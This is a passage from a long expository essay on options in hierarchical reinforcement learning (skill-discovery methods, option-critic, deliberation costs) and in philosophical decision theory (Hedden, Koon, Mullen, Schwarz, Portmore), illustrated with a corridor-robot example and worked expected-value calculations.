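Two options may visit the same states in a different order. Suppose option L takes the robot from the charger to cell 0, then to the door and back to the charger, and option R makes the same trip in reverse. Both end at the charger, and L visits each cell as often as R does, so neither VIC nor DIAYN can distinguish them. In *Variational Option Discovery Algorithms*, Achiam, Edwards and colleagues (2018) introduced VALOR, which applies the discriminator to the whole trajectory. They wanted to encourage options such as "move in a circle" instead of "go to X".

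VALOR's discriminator receives 11 equally spaced observations from each run and uses only the changes between them, so it cannot distinguish two options that keep the agent still in different places. It does not receive actions either, because Achiam and colleagues wanted to prevent the agent from signalling the identifier directly through its actions.

The table gives the mutual information, in bits, for three pairs of equally likely options. The runs last six steps for C and D, three for N and S, and twelve for L and R.

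| Options | First three actions | End state | States visited | Whole path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C and D, from cell 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.37 | 1 |
| N and S, from the charger | 1 | 0 | 0.67 | 1 |
| L and R, from the charger | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The values are exact, so poor training can't explain why the columns disagree. C and D take the same actions and visit the same cells for the first three steps, so no discriminator could tell them apart by that point. N and S differ from the first step, but comparing only their end states doesn't distinguish them.

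In practice the choice of criterion mattered less than one would expect from the table. Achiam and colleagues trained all three methods on simulated robots, with 64 options and three random seeds. The results were similar, though DIAYN was more likely to learn to go to a fixed state and stay there. With a simulated humanoid, VALOR had learned only 40 options after 15,000 rounds of training, and the movements looked very unnatural. In a maze task, a high-level policy using VALOR's options did about as well as an agent that learned from scratch.

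They also trained a simple moving point to perform hundreds of options that the discriminator could distinguish. They warn that these options may only divide the same behaviours more finely, because a large enough discriminator can detect differences too small for a person to notice. A discriminator's ability to tell two options apart is therefore weak evidence that they differ in a way that matters.

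### Distance and exploration

Mutual information also ignores how far apart the outcomes are. *Controllability-Aware Unsupervised Skill Discovery* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2023) explains that this measure stays the same under any invertible relabelling of the states. Two options that end in cells 3 and 4 score 1 bit, the same as two that end at opposite ends of the corridor. The agent therefore has no incentive to travel farther once its options are distinguishable.

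Lipschitz-constrained Skill Discovery (LSD), an earlier method that Park and colleagues build on, adds a measure of distance. It maps each state to a vector φ(s) and rewards movement in the direction given by the identifier z:

$$r=\bigl(\phi(s')-\phi(s)\bigr)^{\top}z,\qquad \lVert\phi(x)-\phi(y)\rVert\le\lVert x-y\rVert$$

The constraint prevents the program from inflating the reward by scaling up φ. In the corridor, φ can be the cell number, and z can be +1 or −1. An option with z = +1 then earns a reward of 1 for going from the charger to cell 4, and a reward of 3 for going from the charger to the door.

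Ordinary distance treats all parts of the state alike. In a task with a robot arm and an object, both LSD and DIAYN learned to move the gripper in many directions but ignored the object. Park and colleagues replaced ordinary distance with a learned one that is larger for changes the current options rarely produce, and their agent learned to push the object around. A 2024 method builds the Wasserstein distance into the mutual-information objective. A distance in the objective measures how much two options differ, even when they are already perfectly distinguishable.

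The discriminator reward can also discourage exploration. In *Explore, Discover and Learn*, Campos, Trott and colleagues (2020) show that with N options the reward can reach log N in a familiar state but is 0 in a new one. The discriminator cannot yet link a new state to any option, so q is 1/N and the reward, log q − log(1/N), is 0. Suppose one option already occupies cells 0 and 1 and another occupies cells 2 and 3. Each receives 1 bit per step, and moving on to cell 4 would lower that reward. In a maze, most of the options that existing methods learned stayed in the first room. Campos and colleagues first fix the range of states to cover, then assign identifiers to regions of it, and then train the policies. The resulting options covered much more of the maze.

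Better training would not remove every problem of this kind. In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026) analyse the exact DIAYN objective, without errors from a learned discriminator. In their five-state example, one action at the start reveals an unknown bit that determines how the environment works, and the alternatives reveal nothing about it. Every optimal set of options reveals the bit with a probability of at most 1/2. The example is artificial, and they score each set by its worst case, but it shows that the options an agent can best tell apart need not be the ones that teach it most about its environment.

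### Options that earn reward

An agent with a task could do without goals and discriminators and keep whatever options help it earn reward. Bacon, Harb and Precup (2016), in *The Option-Critic Architecture*, showed how to train option policies and termination conditions this way. The designer chooses only the number of options. Every option can start in any state, and the program adjusts the options' parameters to increase the expected return.

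For the option policies, this works much as it does without options. Each update makes an action more likely if it leads to a higher return while that option is running. For the termination condition, the direction of the update depends on the advantage of the running option o in the state s′ where the agent has just arrived:

$$A(s',o)=Q(s',o)-V(s'),\qquad \Delta\beta_o(s')\;\propto\;-A(s',o)$$

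Q(s′, o) is the value of continuing with o, and V(s′) is the value of choosing again. If choosing again is worth more, the update raises the probability of stopping.

With the charger again worth 10 and the door 12, continuing with D from the charger is worth 6.04. Its advantage there is therefore −3.96, and each update makes D more likely to stop. If the values stay the same, D eventually stops at the charger every time, which makes it a copy of C when started from cell 0. VIC would give the original pair its highest score, but option-critic removes the difference between them because keeping it would reduce reward.

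Bacon and colleagues tested the method in the four-room grid and moved the goal after 1,000 episodes. On average over 350 runs, the agent with options recovered faster than two agents without them. Its options tended to stop near the doorways, although the researchers had not marked doorways as useful.

But options trained this way often degenerate. According to Klissarov and colleagues, they tend to shrink to single steps, or one option runs all the time. Both can follow from the formula for the advantage. If the high-level policy always picks the best option, V is the maximum of the Q values and the advantage is never positive. Updates can then raise the probability of stopping but never lower it, so errors in the estimates gradually shorten the options. If the high-level policy sometimes picks a worse option, the best one has a positive advantage and runs for longer and longer. Eysenbach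 and colleagues add that the high-level policy stops selecting options that look bad, so these get no chance to improve.

Primitive actions are enough to earn the best possible return, so an objective that contains only the return gives no reason to keep longer options. As *Learnings Options End-to-End for Continuous Action Tasks* (2017) notes, they tend to disappear in the long run. *When Waiting is not an Option* (Harb, Bacon and colleagues, 2017) addresses this by adding a deliberation cost η, a penalty applied whenever the agent switches options. The termination update then uses A + η in place of A. If an option continues with probability κ at each step, its average penalty per step is (1 − γκ)η. With a discount factor of 0.9, this is η for a one-step option and 0.28η for an option with κ = 0.8.

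At the charger, D's advantage was −3.96. If the values stay fixed, adding a cost of 3 leaves the sum negative, so D learns to stop there and turns into C. A cost of 5 makes the sum positive, and D learns to continue to the door. Whether the robot ends up with one option or two therefore depends on the cost the designer chose, and Klissarov and colleagues describe finding a more general solution as an open problem. A later variant, the termination critic, instead trains the termination condition to make the end state as predictable as possible. The original method remains in use. *Temporally Extended Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026), which deals with neural networks made up of many specialised parts, builds on both of its update rules.

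### Continuous spaces of options

An option identifier can also be a vector of real numbers, which gives a system infinitely many identifiers. In HIRO, a method from 2018 that Klissarov and colleagues describe, the high-level policy outputs a vector g that specifies a desired change in the state, and the lower level earns more reward the closer it comes to making that change. Such systems rely on similar vectors producing similar behaviour. Achiam and colleagues found some evidence of this when they interpolated between the learned vectors of two options and got fairly smooth transitions between their paths.

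*Hierarchical Behaviour Spaces* defines its options through weights on several reward functions. Its predecessor, Scalable Option Learning, had one option for each reward function. In the newer method, the high-level policy picks a weight between 0 and 1 for each function, and a single policy network, which receives the weights as input, learns to maximise

$$\rho_1R_1+\rho_2R_2+\cdots+\rho_nR_n$$

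The high-level policy also picks how many steps the option runs, which can be any power of two from 1 to 128. An option therefore consists of a list of weights and a duration.

Mixing rewards can produce a behavior that neither reward produces alone, as the corridor shows. Suppose R₁ gives 1 for reaching the charger, R₂ gives 1 for reaching the door, and the run ends at whichever comes first. With all the weight on R₁, the robot goes left from both cell 4 and cell 5, and with all the weight on R₂, it goes right from both. With equal weights, it goes to the nearer target, left from cell 4 and right from cell 5, because that takes one step instead of two.

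These two cells also show that there can be far more identifiers than behaviours. The robot goes left from cell 4 if ρ₁ is greater than 0.9ρ₂, and left from cell 5 if 0.9ρ₁ is greater than ρ₂, so apart from ties, infinitely many pairs of weights produce only three policies. In the experiments, the high-level policy worked better when it chose each weight from a few fixed values than when it could choose any number. Leaving the weights unnormalised helped slightly, even though it allows redundant vectors, such as (1, 1) and (0.5, 0.5) in the corridor.

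The test was NetHack, a long and difficult dungeon game, with five reward functions, including rewards for exploring, eating and finding better armour. In runs of 40 billion steps with five random seeds, the method started more slowly than its competitors, overtook them after about 5 billion steps and finished with a higher return. Adding reward functions generally improved its results but worsened those of Scalable Option Learning. Changing the high-level policy's time horizon made little difference, so the advantage probably came from better exploration rather than from long-range planning.

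### Is the hierarchy in the algorithm?

The same network can learn different options under different objectives. Klissarov and colleagues argue that the algorithm, not the architecture, defines hierarchical reinforcement learning. A system may have a separate network for each option, one network that takes a goal as input, or a single network that doesn't explicitly represent the options. They argue that all of these have a variable that governs behaviour over many steps.

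The failures of option-critic support half of this claim. An agent with a high-level policy and four option policies may still choose an option again at every step, so a hierarchical architecture does not guarantee a hierarchy. Option-critic's hierarchical algorithm did not guarantee one either. Whether the agent's options last more than a step depends on what it learned.

The architecture also limits which options are possible. L and R need memory because the robot passes through the same cells in both directions, so a policy that depends only on the current cell cannot implement either. If one robot has learned C and D, another has been given the same two options by a programmer, and both have the same high-level policy, they behave identically and a planner can use the same option models for both. The learning algorithm explains how the first robot got its options, but we can tell which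 options either robot has without knowing the algorithm.

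## Are an agent's options its outer actions or its decisions?

A designer lists a robot's primitive actions in advance, but nobody has made such a list for a hiker at the edge of a river. Decision theorists disagree about what counts as one of her options in the decision-theoretic sense. Some include outer actions, such as wading across, while others include only decisions, such as deciding to wade across.

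### What an agent can make true

Much of the dispute goes back to two definitions. Richard Jeffrey treated actions, states of the world and outcomes as propositions. In the 1960s he defined an option in decision theory as a proposition that the agent has the power to make true at will. He later added that the agent can be sure of the proposition if he wants it to be true. An agent can meet either condition without the other. For example, a swimmer may be able to reach the far bank but not be sure that he will, or be sure that he will when he can't.

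In 1981, David Lewis started from a partition, a set of propositions of which exactly one must be true. The agent can make any one of them true at will, but cannot make anything more specific true at will. The propositions therefore describe what the agent is doing in as much detail as the agent controls.

Schwarz, in *What are our options? (again)*, argues that on Lewis's definition many agents have no options. In his example, Bob stands in front of a button that he suspects, correctly, is a light switch. He can press it or leave it alone. Because the button is a switch, whenever Bob presses it he also makes true the more specific proposition that he presses a button that is a light switch. The same goes for leaving it alone. So the most specific propositions Bob can make true, which are the ones Lewis's definition asks for, all include the fact that the button is a switch. None of them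 covers the possibility that it isn't, so they don't form a partition, and by the letter of the definition Bob has no decision-theoretic options.

Schwarz had earlier proposed a repair that requires Bob to have full control over the proposition, meaning that he can make anything uncertain that follows from it either true or false. Bob can't make it false that the button is a light switch, so this requirement excludes the overly specific propositions. But it still allows the proposition that Bob presses the button if and only if it is a light switch, since he can make this true by pressing and false by not pressing. Suppose he will win a prize for pressing light switches and leaving all other buttons alone. The proposition then guarantees the prize, even though Bob doesn't know whether pressing the button will win it.

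### The hiker who doubts she can cross

In an example of Hedden's, Jane comes to a raging creek on a hike. She could in fact ford it, look for an easier crossing upstream or turn back. But the water is fast and mid-thigh deep, and she seriously doubts that she can get across. Suppose that crossing is worth 10 to her, turning back 0 and falling in −30, and that she gives herself a 60% chance of crossing. Fording the creek has an expected utility of 10, because she fords it only if she gets across. Setting out to ford it has an expected utility of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−30) = −6. She ought to turn back, but a theorist who counts fording the creek among her decision-theoretic options would conclude that she ought to ford it.

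Koon (2020), in *Options Must Be External*, sets out the three requirements on decision-theoretic options that Hedden adopts. The agent must be able to take each option, and she must believe that she can. The third requirement, supervenience, is that any two agents with the same beliefs and desires must have the same options.

Hedden defends supervenience by imagining Twin Jane, who has exactly Jane's beliefs and desires but faces a creek she can't ford. Suppose fording is the best thing Jane can do, and counts as a decision-theoretic option for her but not for her twin. Then Jane ought to ford and Twin Jane ought to go home, although neither could tell which position she was in. If both went home, only Jane would deserve criticism. And anyone who assumed both were rational would have to predict different behaviour from the same beliefs and desires.

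Hedden concludes that decision-theoretic options are decisions, or more exactly, propositions of the form "S decides at t to φ", where S is the agent, t is a time and φ is an action. These propositions must exclude one another, S must be able to make each of them true, and the set must be as large as these conditions allow. Jane and Twin Jane can both decide to ford the creek, however strong the current is. Similarly, a corridor robot can send its wheels the signal to go right even if the wheels have jammed.

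### Hidden interveners

Hedden's proposal assumes that only a person's own mind limits which decisions she can make. Cases like one Harry Frankfurt introduced in 1969, in a discussion of moral responsibility, cast doubt on this. An observer secretly monitors a man's deliberation and will intervene if he is about to make a decision the observer doesn't want. The man happens to decide as the observer wants, so the observer never intervenes. Yet the man could not have decided otherwise, and the reason lay outside his mind. Another man with the same beliefs and desires, but no such observer, could have.

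Hedden replied that the demands of rationality don't apply to someone whose decisions an intervener would block. Koon answers with a man who has saved some money and thinks he can decide to invest it, buy lottery tickets or jump into a woodchipper. Unknown to him, a guardian angel would block only the decision to jump. He doesn't want to jump, and he wastes his money on lottery tickets. It would be odd to exempt him from the demands of rationality because the angel would have stopped him from deciding to jump.

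In 2015 Hedden narrowed the excuse to cases where the intervener would block the decision that looks best. Koon then replaces the angel with an imp that would block the decision to invest. The man can still buy lottery tickets or jump, and jumping would still be irrational.

Even if Hedden could set aside everyone with an intervener, the rest might not know which decisions they can make. Mullen (2018) points out in *Options for Decision Theory* that a person may suspect an intervener where there is none. Addictions and phobias can raise the same doubt without an intervener, since a smoker may be unable to decide to quit and not know it. Schwarz, in *The Mystery of Agency*, is less sure about phobias, because perhaps someone terrified of spiders can decide to touch one and just doesn't want to.

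Koon's most general argument, which needs no intervener, is that any person could have a duplicate in exactly the same mental state who dies an instant later, say by being hit by a bus she didn't see. Choosing takes time, even if all one chooses is a decision, so the duplicate can't carry out any of the choices that seem open to her. She therefore has no decision-theoretic options, by the ability requirement, and neither does the original person, by supervenience. The argument applies to everyone at every moment, so it implies that nobody ever has decision-theoretic options.

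Hedden has said in another context that an ideally rational agent would need no time to decide. Koon replies that this would explain why people fall short of perfect rationality, but not how they could have no decision-theoretic options. One requirement must be dropped, and Koon drops supervenience. Without the ability requirement, people would be at fault for failing to end war this instant.

Mullen offers a way to avoid this choice. He applies the ability requirement to the verdict about what an agent ought to do, not to her decision-theoretic options, so she ought to do as much as she can of whatever looks best. If pulling a lever looks best and a demon would stop her just before she succeeded, she ought to try to pull it. If she couldn't even decide to pull it, there would be nothing she ought to do. On this rule, the duplicate in front of the bus has the same decision-theoretic options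 as the original, but there is nothing the duplicate ought to do. Koon's argument then fails, because an agent can have decision-theoretic options that she is unable to carry out.

The rule gives a strange result in the case of the imp, however. The man can't decide to invest, so there is nothing he ought to do. Mullen adds that an agent ought not to choose anything that looks worse than another of her decision-theoretic options, so the man ought not to jump. But by the same rule he ought not to buy lottery tickets, which leaves him with no permissible choice, even though buying tickets would cost him a few dollars and jumping would kill him.

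Without supervenience, Koon sees no reason to restrict decision-theoretic options to decisions, and proposes to build them from the smallest movements an agent consciously controls. Each one specifies what the agent does with every muscle and mental faculty over a short interval. If a person can't choose between moving a hand six micrometres and seven, the two count as the same movement. This gives everyone far more decision-theoretic options than anyone could list. Koon accepts that, and suspects that a detailed theory of decisions would have the same problem, because each way of positioning the body corresponds to a different decision.

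Even if Koon is right about supervenience, Jane's problem remains. A patient recovering from surgery may doubt that she can raise her arm, and "she raises her arm" leaves out the possibility of failure, just as "she fords the creek" does. Koon argues that people may often know better which simple movements they can make than which decisions they can make. This is hard to accept for intentional movements, because they have to be caused by decisions. Anything that blocks every decision to raise the arm also stops the patient from raising it intentionally, whereas paralysis stops only the movement. She should therefore never be more confident that she can raise her arm intentionally than that she can make some decision that would cause her to raise it.

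### Movements the agent is certain of

Jane and the patient are both in doubt, so outer actions may still qualify as options when there is no doubt. Howard Sobel required an agent to be certain that she can perform each of her decision-theoretic options. Mullen motivates this requirement with two levers that each pay $100, one of which the agent thinks has a 50% chance of jamming. Pulling the unreliable lever has an expected payoff of $100, because the agent counts as pulling it only if it moves. An agent who compared the two outer actions would therefore be indifferent, when she should obviously pull the reliable lever. The certainty requirement excludes pulling the unreliable lever as an option. Mullen allows for doubts that affect every alternative equally, such as the chance of a heart attack in the next few seconds, because they don't change the ranking.

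Being certain that you can do something isn't enough to make it an option, though. Schwarz imagines a person who will get a reward for closing her eyes unintentionally and a punishment for closing them intentionally. She can't make herself close them unintentionally, so she sensibly decides to keep them open. Let the reward be worth 10, the punishment −10 and open eyes 0. Since she has decided to keep her eyes open, if they do close, it will probably be by accident, say nine times out of ten. The expected utility of closing her eyes is then 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−10) = 8, which is higher than the 0 for keeping them open. But if she acts on this calculation, she will close them intentionally and get −10. She may be completely certain that she can close her eyes, but the calculation still goes wrong because "she closes her eyes" covers both the accident and the intentional act, and she can choose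 only the second.

An agent's intention can matter even when the reward doesn't depend on it. In a case that Mullen adapts from Sobel, the payoffs depend only on which levers the agent pulls. She has to pull lever a or lever b, then make a second pull on either lever. Either a pays $2 per pull and b pays nothing, or b pays $3 per pull and a pays nothing, and she considers the two equally likely. If she pulls b first, a stops working. If she pulls a first, she finds out which lever pays, and she can use this information as long as she hasn't already decided on her second pull.

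| What the agent decides | Expected payoff |
|---|---|
| Pull a, and leave the second pull open | $3.50 |
| Pull b, after which only b works | $3.00 |
| Pull a, then b | $2.50 |
| Pull a twice | $2.00 |

The best decision is to pull a and leave the second pull open. But suppose the agent thinks that if she pulled a, there is a 35% chance she would be committing herself to pulling it twice and a 65% chance she would be leaving the second pull open. The outer action "pull a" then has an expected payoff of 0.35 × $2 + 0.65 × $3.50 = $2.975. This is less than the $3 for pulling b, so an agent who compared these outer actions would pull b, even though she is certain that she can pull either lever.

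If an agent's plan is still up to her, she can rule out a bad plan instead of allowing for the chance that she will choose it. But then she is choosing the plan as well as the pull, so "pull a" doesn't fully describe her choice. Mullen concludes that decision-theoretic options are the decisions the agent is certain she can make.

Jane's problem also arises for decisions. Brenda, another hiker, thinks there is an even chance that a demon will strike her down just before she can decide to ford a creek. Suppose continuing the hike is worth 2, going home 1 and an attack by the demon −100. "Brenda decides to ford the creek" has an expected utility of 2, because it is true only if the demon doesn't strike. But the gamble she faces is worth 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × (−100) = −49.

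For such cases, Mullen replaces the decision with the conditional "if Brenda were able to decide to ford the creek, she would." This conditional can be true even if the demon strikes first, so its expected utility includes the danger. But a conditional isn't something anyone does, inwardly or outwardly, so Mullen has to give up the idea that every decision-theoretic option is an action.

### Choices without a description

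Schwarz first asks which things an agent can do, then how to describe them. On this account, a decision is an inner control state, not necessarily conscious, that links an agent's beliefs and desires to its behaviour. A decision is available if the agent would make it given suitably different beliefs or desires, and an agent can do something if an available decision would bring it about. A walker's beliefs and desires affect which way she goes at a fork in a path, but someone who falls out of a helicopter will hit the ground whatever she believes or wants.

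Schwarz then considers four conditions on the propositions that represent an agent's choices:

- Ability: some available decision would make the proposition true.
- Cover: for anything that an available decision would make true, there is a decision-theoretic option that would bring it about if the agent chose it.
- Maximality: no other decision-theoretic option entails the proposition.
- Certainty: the agent could rationally become certain of the proposition just by making a decision.

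Without Ability, a theorist could tell a walker at a fork to fly. Without Cover, the walker's decision-theoretic options might not include turning left. Maximality excludes "close your eyes" if "close your eyes intentionally" is a decision-theoretic option.

Schwarz's certainty condition differs from Sobel's. Suppose the walker has two berries, and knows that one is a blueberry and the other a poisonous tutsan berry, but not which is which. She is certain that she can eat the blueberry, because she can eat either one. But no decision would make her certain that she was eating the blueberry. Schwarz's condition therefore excludes "eat the blueberry", as it should, while Sobel's seems to admit it. Mullen replies that if "she can" means that she would succeed if she decided to, then she isn't certain that she can eat the blueberry, so Sobel's condition excludes it too.

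Cover and certainty are hard to satisfy together. In an example of Jeffrey's, an experienced marksman adjusts his posture to the wind and the quality of his rifle. He controls thousands of slightly different postures, so Cover requires thousands of propositions. The certainty condition requires that he could become certain of any one of them just by deciding. "I aim at the target" doesn't distinguish between the postures. A proposition giving the exact torques in his joints would, but he doesn't know what those torques are.

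Replacing the postures with decisions of the kind Hedden proposes doesn't help. "I decide to shoot at the target" is again too general. If one of the marksman's decision-theoretic options were instead to decide on a particular set of torques, someone could offer him a prize for deciding on exactly that set, and he would be irrational if he failed to win it, which is clearly false. People can also doubt what they have decided, or whether they have decided at all, so decisions don't automatically satisfy the certainty condition either.

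Jeffrey's solution was to represent a choice by a set of probabilities instead of a single proposition. Suppose a robot assigns a 20% probability to something stopping it from moving left. Its choice is then a gamble with a 0.8 probability of moving left and a 0.2 probability of staying where it is. Schwarz thinks this is partly right but asks how the robot could work out which gambles are available. If it learns that the floor may be slippery, the probabilities might both change to 0.5. A programmer could write a formula for slippery floors, but not for everything else the robot might learn.

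Schwarz therefore adds new elements to the agent's probability function. Each control state X has its own element X\*, a primitive option proposition. When the agent chooses X\*, it becomes certain of X\*, and this brings about X. X\* is connected to X only causally. It doesn't mean "I decide to move left" or describe an electrical signal or nerve impulse. The agent can still learn from experience what tends to happen when it chooses X\*, and calculate the expected utility of X\* in the usual way. The robot's 0.8 is now the probability of moving left given X\*. If the robot learns that the floor may be slippery, this probability changes but X\* stays the same.

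This removes the conflict between the conditions. None of the new elements entails another, so Maximality holds. There is one for each control state, so Cover holds too, and the marksman can have thousands of them without being able to describe a single posture. He can also become certain of X\* without evidence, because it makes no claim about the world. If that means X\* isn't a proposition, Schwarz is willing to give up the word, because an expected-utility calculation needs only something that can have a probability.

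An agent may still be unable to make some of the decisions that count as its options. If a demon would block the control state for turning left, the agent's probability function still contains the element for that state. Schwarz also imagines a demon that switches the agent's decisions, so that an agent with good reason to turn left decides to turn right. Such an agent doesn't choose the option with the highest expected utility, however rational it is. Schwarz sets these cases aside and restricts decision theory to agents with full control over their decisions. This restriction is close to Hedden's first reply, and the man with the guardian angel is a counterexample to both.

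Schwarz has since suggested why an agent might treat all its choices as available even if they aren't. Suppose a robot suspects that a demon will block one of its motor commands. It could consider trying to give the command instead, but then it would have to ask whether the demon would block the attempt. A designer might do better to build the robot so that it never doubts that its commands are available. Its certainty would then be a useful simplification rather than a special insight into its abilities. This would explain why deliberation seems to start from choices that can't fail, but it doesn't settle whether the man with the guardian angel deserves criticism.

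Everyday advice is nearly always about outer actions, which may seem puzzling if decision-theoretic options are inner states or events. Schwarz attributes this to speakers ignoring remote possibilities. Someone who says that a doctor ought to give drug A ignores the chance that the packet contains something else. If someone has switched the drugs, it is more accurate to say that the doctor ought to give the drug in that packet, or that she ought to try to give it if she might be about to have a seizure.

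The view also affects how we judge mistakes. Mullen describes a man who knows that one box contains £1,000 and another £5,000. He decides to open the second but absent-mindedly opens the first. If his decision-theoretic options were decisions, he chose the best one, and the failure came afterwards. Mullen accepts this result, even though it is natural to say that the man didn't do what he ought to have done.

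### The command "up" and the move up

Reinforcement learning also needs a distinction between what an agent chooses and what happens as a result. In the grid of four rooms that Sutton and colleagues used, the command "up" moves the agent up with probability 2/3 and in each of the other three directions with probability 1/9. Suppose that the cell above the agent is worth 9, the cells to the left and below are worth 0, and the cell to the right is worth −36. The value of the command is then

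$$\tfrac{2}{3}(9)+\tfrac{1}{9}(0)+\tfrac{1}{9}(0)+\tfrac{1}{9}(-36)=2$$

The result "moves up" is worth 9, because it includes only the cases in which the command works. The agent can also wait, which is worth 4. An agent that treated "moves up" as something it could choose would prefer it to waiting, so it would give the command and get 2 on average instead of 4.

A learning program could make this mistake if it recorded the observed moves instead of the commands. Every entry under "up" would have a value of 9, and the harmful accidents would appear under "right". More data wouldn't correct the error. The program couldn't work out the commands from the moves either. If the agent gives the four commands equally often, a third of its upward moves come from "left", "right" or "down".

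The standard equation for the value of a primitive action avoids the confusion:

$$Q(s,a)=\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\bigl[r(s,a,s')+\gamma V(s')\bigr]$$

Here a is the command, s′ is the resulting state, and r(s, a, s′) is the reward for the step. The command plays the same role as X\* in Schwarz's account, because its effects depend on the circumstances and the agent can learn those effects. Schwarz notes that models in artificial intelligence commonly have this form, although theorists rarely distinguish the motor command from the element that represents it.

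The same applies to a whole option. Suppose the corridor robot's wheels slip one time in five and leave it where it was. With the charger worth 10, running C from cell 2 is worth 7.56, compared with 8 if the wheels never slip, because the robot may need several attempts to move. The high-level policy selects C, and reaching the charger is a result of running it.

The mathematics therefore supports a distinction between choices and results, but it doesn't require choices to be decisions. A modeller can let the action *a* stand for a motor signal, a torque or a turn of the wheels. In the original corridor, "right" always moves the robot one cell, so the modeller could treat the movement as the primitive action without changing any value. Koon's small bodily movements would serve equally well as primitive actions for an agent whose muscles never failed.

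An MDP can't settle the argument about hidden interveners either, because the modeller stipulates which actions are available in each state. If the wheels might jam, the modeller can include this in the transition probabilities and treat the signal to the wheels as the action. If something might block the signal, the modeller can include that too and treat an earlier event as the action. To keep possible failures in the calculation, the modeller has to place the action before the first point where something might go wrong. In a real robot, that point usually comes before the wheels turn.

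## Can a course of action that takes many steps be chosen now?

When the robot picks D in cell 0, it makes six moves before it reaches the door. Under call-and-return, one choice settles all six. But a person who decides in January to write an article by June has to keep at it for months, and she could stop on any day. It is therefore unclear whether in January she chooses the whole course, its first step, or a commitment that she can later drop.

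### The professor who would not finish

The Professor Procrastinate example comes from a 1986 paper by Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter. In the version that Hedden discusses, the editors of a prestigious volume invite the professor to write an article. It would be best to accept and write the article, and worst to accept and not write it, because she would annoy the editors and lose later invitations. She can write it, but believes that if she accepts, she will keep putting it off.

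Suppose that accepting and writing is worth 10, declining 0 and accepting without writing −10, and that she gives herself a 10% chance of writing if she accepts. Accepting then has an expected value of 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × (−10) = −8, so she ought to decline. But she is also able to accept and write, which is worth 10. It seems that she ought to decline and also that she ought to accept and write, although she can't do both.

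Jackson and Pargetter argue that she can still do everything she ought to do, since she ought to decline only because she wouldn't write the article. If she did accept and write it, she would have had no obligation to decline, and she would have met all her obligations. Hedden points out that this argument works only if her obligations depend on what she will actually do. If they depend on what she believes in January, writing the article later can't change them.

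Hedden's own solution follows from the view that decision-theoretic options are decisions. In January the professor can decide to decline, or decide to accept and leave the writing for later. Philosophers disagree about whether she can also decide to accept and write. Michael Bratman, as Hedden interprets him, holds that people can't make a decision if they believe they won't carry it out. Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle supports this. Someone offers you a large sum for deciding now to drink, in an hour, a toxin that would make you ill for a while. If you make the decision, you get the money whether or not you drink. But you know you would reconsider when the time came, so it seems you can't make the decision. Elizabeth Anscombe thought such decisions were possible. Her example is a prisoner who decides not to betray his comrades while knowing he will crack under torture.

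The professor doesn't need to settle this. Even if she can decide to accept and write, she expects the decision to fail nine times out of ten, so it is also worth −8. The full course of action is worth 10, but she would probably not complete it. She ought to decide to decline, and on Hedden's view that is all she ought to do.

The value of an option under a high-level policy μ treats later choices in the same way. Each end state counts for what the agent will get by following μ from there, even if μ chooses badly. Suppose the door is worth 12, waiting costs 1 per step, and the robot can leave the corridor from cell 0 for a value of 0. If μ picks D at the charger, then C is worth −2.71 + 0.729 × 6.04 = 1.69 from cell 0, and the robot should set off. If μ waits at the charger forever, C is worth −2.71 + 0.729 × (−10) = −10, and the robot should leave. A planner that assumed the best later choices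 would give C a value of 1.69 in both cases.

Under call-and-return, the composite option "C, then D" would solve the robot's problem, because it replaces two choices with one. The professor could do something similar only if she had a way to bind herself, such as a contract with a penalty for not delivering.

### What an agent can secure

Hedden's solution may seem too lenient, since the professor avoids the work by expecting to be lazy. Hedden replies that her decision to decline was not a mistake, though she may still deserve criticism for being weak-willed, or for believing without good evidence that she is.

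Douglas Portmore's *What Are Our Options?* allows a whole course of action to be a decision-theoretic option if the agent can "scrupulously" secure it at the time, which roughly means that she would carry it out if she now had the attitudes she ought to have. On a related account of obligation in Portmore's *Acts, Attitudes, and Rational Choice* (2014), a later act is obligatory now if and only if every set of attitudes the agent may permissibly have at the next moment is certain to lead to her doing it intentionally. The relevant attitudes are mental states that respond to reasons, such as beliefs, desires and intentions.

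This account distinguishes between two professors who behave identically. One would certainly write the article if she firmly resolved today to write it, but she makes no such resolution. The other would put it off no matter what she resolved today. If a firm resolution is part of every permissible set of attitudes, the first professor ought to accept and write the article, and her expected laziness is no excuse. The second is not obligated today to write it, because nothing she could think or intend today would make her do it.

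On Portmore's account, obligations can change with time. In one of his examples, Alejandra promises her father that she will join the Navy on her birthday. The day before, she joins the Army, which rules out joining the Navy. She is then no longer obligated to join the Navy, although she may owe her father an apology. Similarly, the second professor may have no obligation in January to write in June, but acquire one in June, when an intention to start writing would be effective.

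Portmore's requirement of certainty is very strict. It concerns objective chance, which doesn't depend on what the agent knows. If there is a real chance that illness will stop the first professor from writing, then writing in June isn't yet obligatory in January, however firm her resolution. The account also gives up something Hedden wants, because two professors with the same beliefs and desires could have different obligations if one's resolution would last and the other's would not. Possibly neither could tell whether hers would last.

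### One person at two times

Hedden's solution is part of a more general view that requirements of rationality apply to a person at a particular time, not over a stretch of time. On this view, only the individual decisions within a course of action that takes years can be rational or irrational, not the course of action itself.

Hedden tests this on a case adapted from Derek Parfit. A left-wing Russian nobleman, aged 20, knows that he will be right-wing by middle age. He will inherit $100,000 at 60. He can sign a contract now that will give $50,000 of it to left-wing causes, and at 60 he can give the other $50,000 to right-wing causes. At 20 he prefers to sign, regardless of what he will do later, because his gift will either help the left or cancel out the later gift to the right. At 60 he will prefer to give to the right, regardless of what he did at 20. But making both gifts would waste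 the whole inheritance, and at both ages he would rather make neither gift than both.

Many philosophers have argued that preferences that lead to such results must be irrational. If the nobleman ought to make each gift but ought not to make both, he can't do everything he ought to do. Hedden denies that he ought not to make both, because making both gifts is a sequence of actions and not a decision. The case has the structure of a prisoner's dilemma, in which two people each do what is best for themselves and both end up worse off. Few people would conclude that the two prisoners together are an irrational agent.

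The nobleman can still decide now on the whole sequence. If he believes that he will stick to whatever he decides, he ought to decide to give to the left and never to the right, and it would be irrational to sign the contract and leave the second gift open. If he believes that he can't bind his older self, he may rationally sign, and at 60 he may rationally give to the right, even though the inheritance will then be gone.

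Hedden's view therefore allows people to choose a long course of action now, in the sense that they can decide about all of it. But it gives the older nobleman no reason to respect the younger one's decision. As Hedden acknowledges, some philosophers, including Bratman, think that a rational agent must be able to form intentions that guide its later actions.

### Intentions that resist reconsideration

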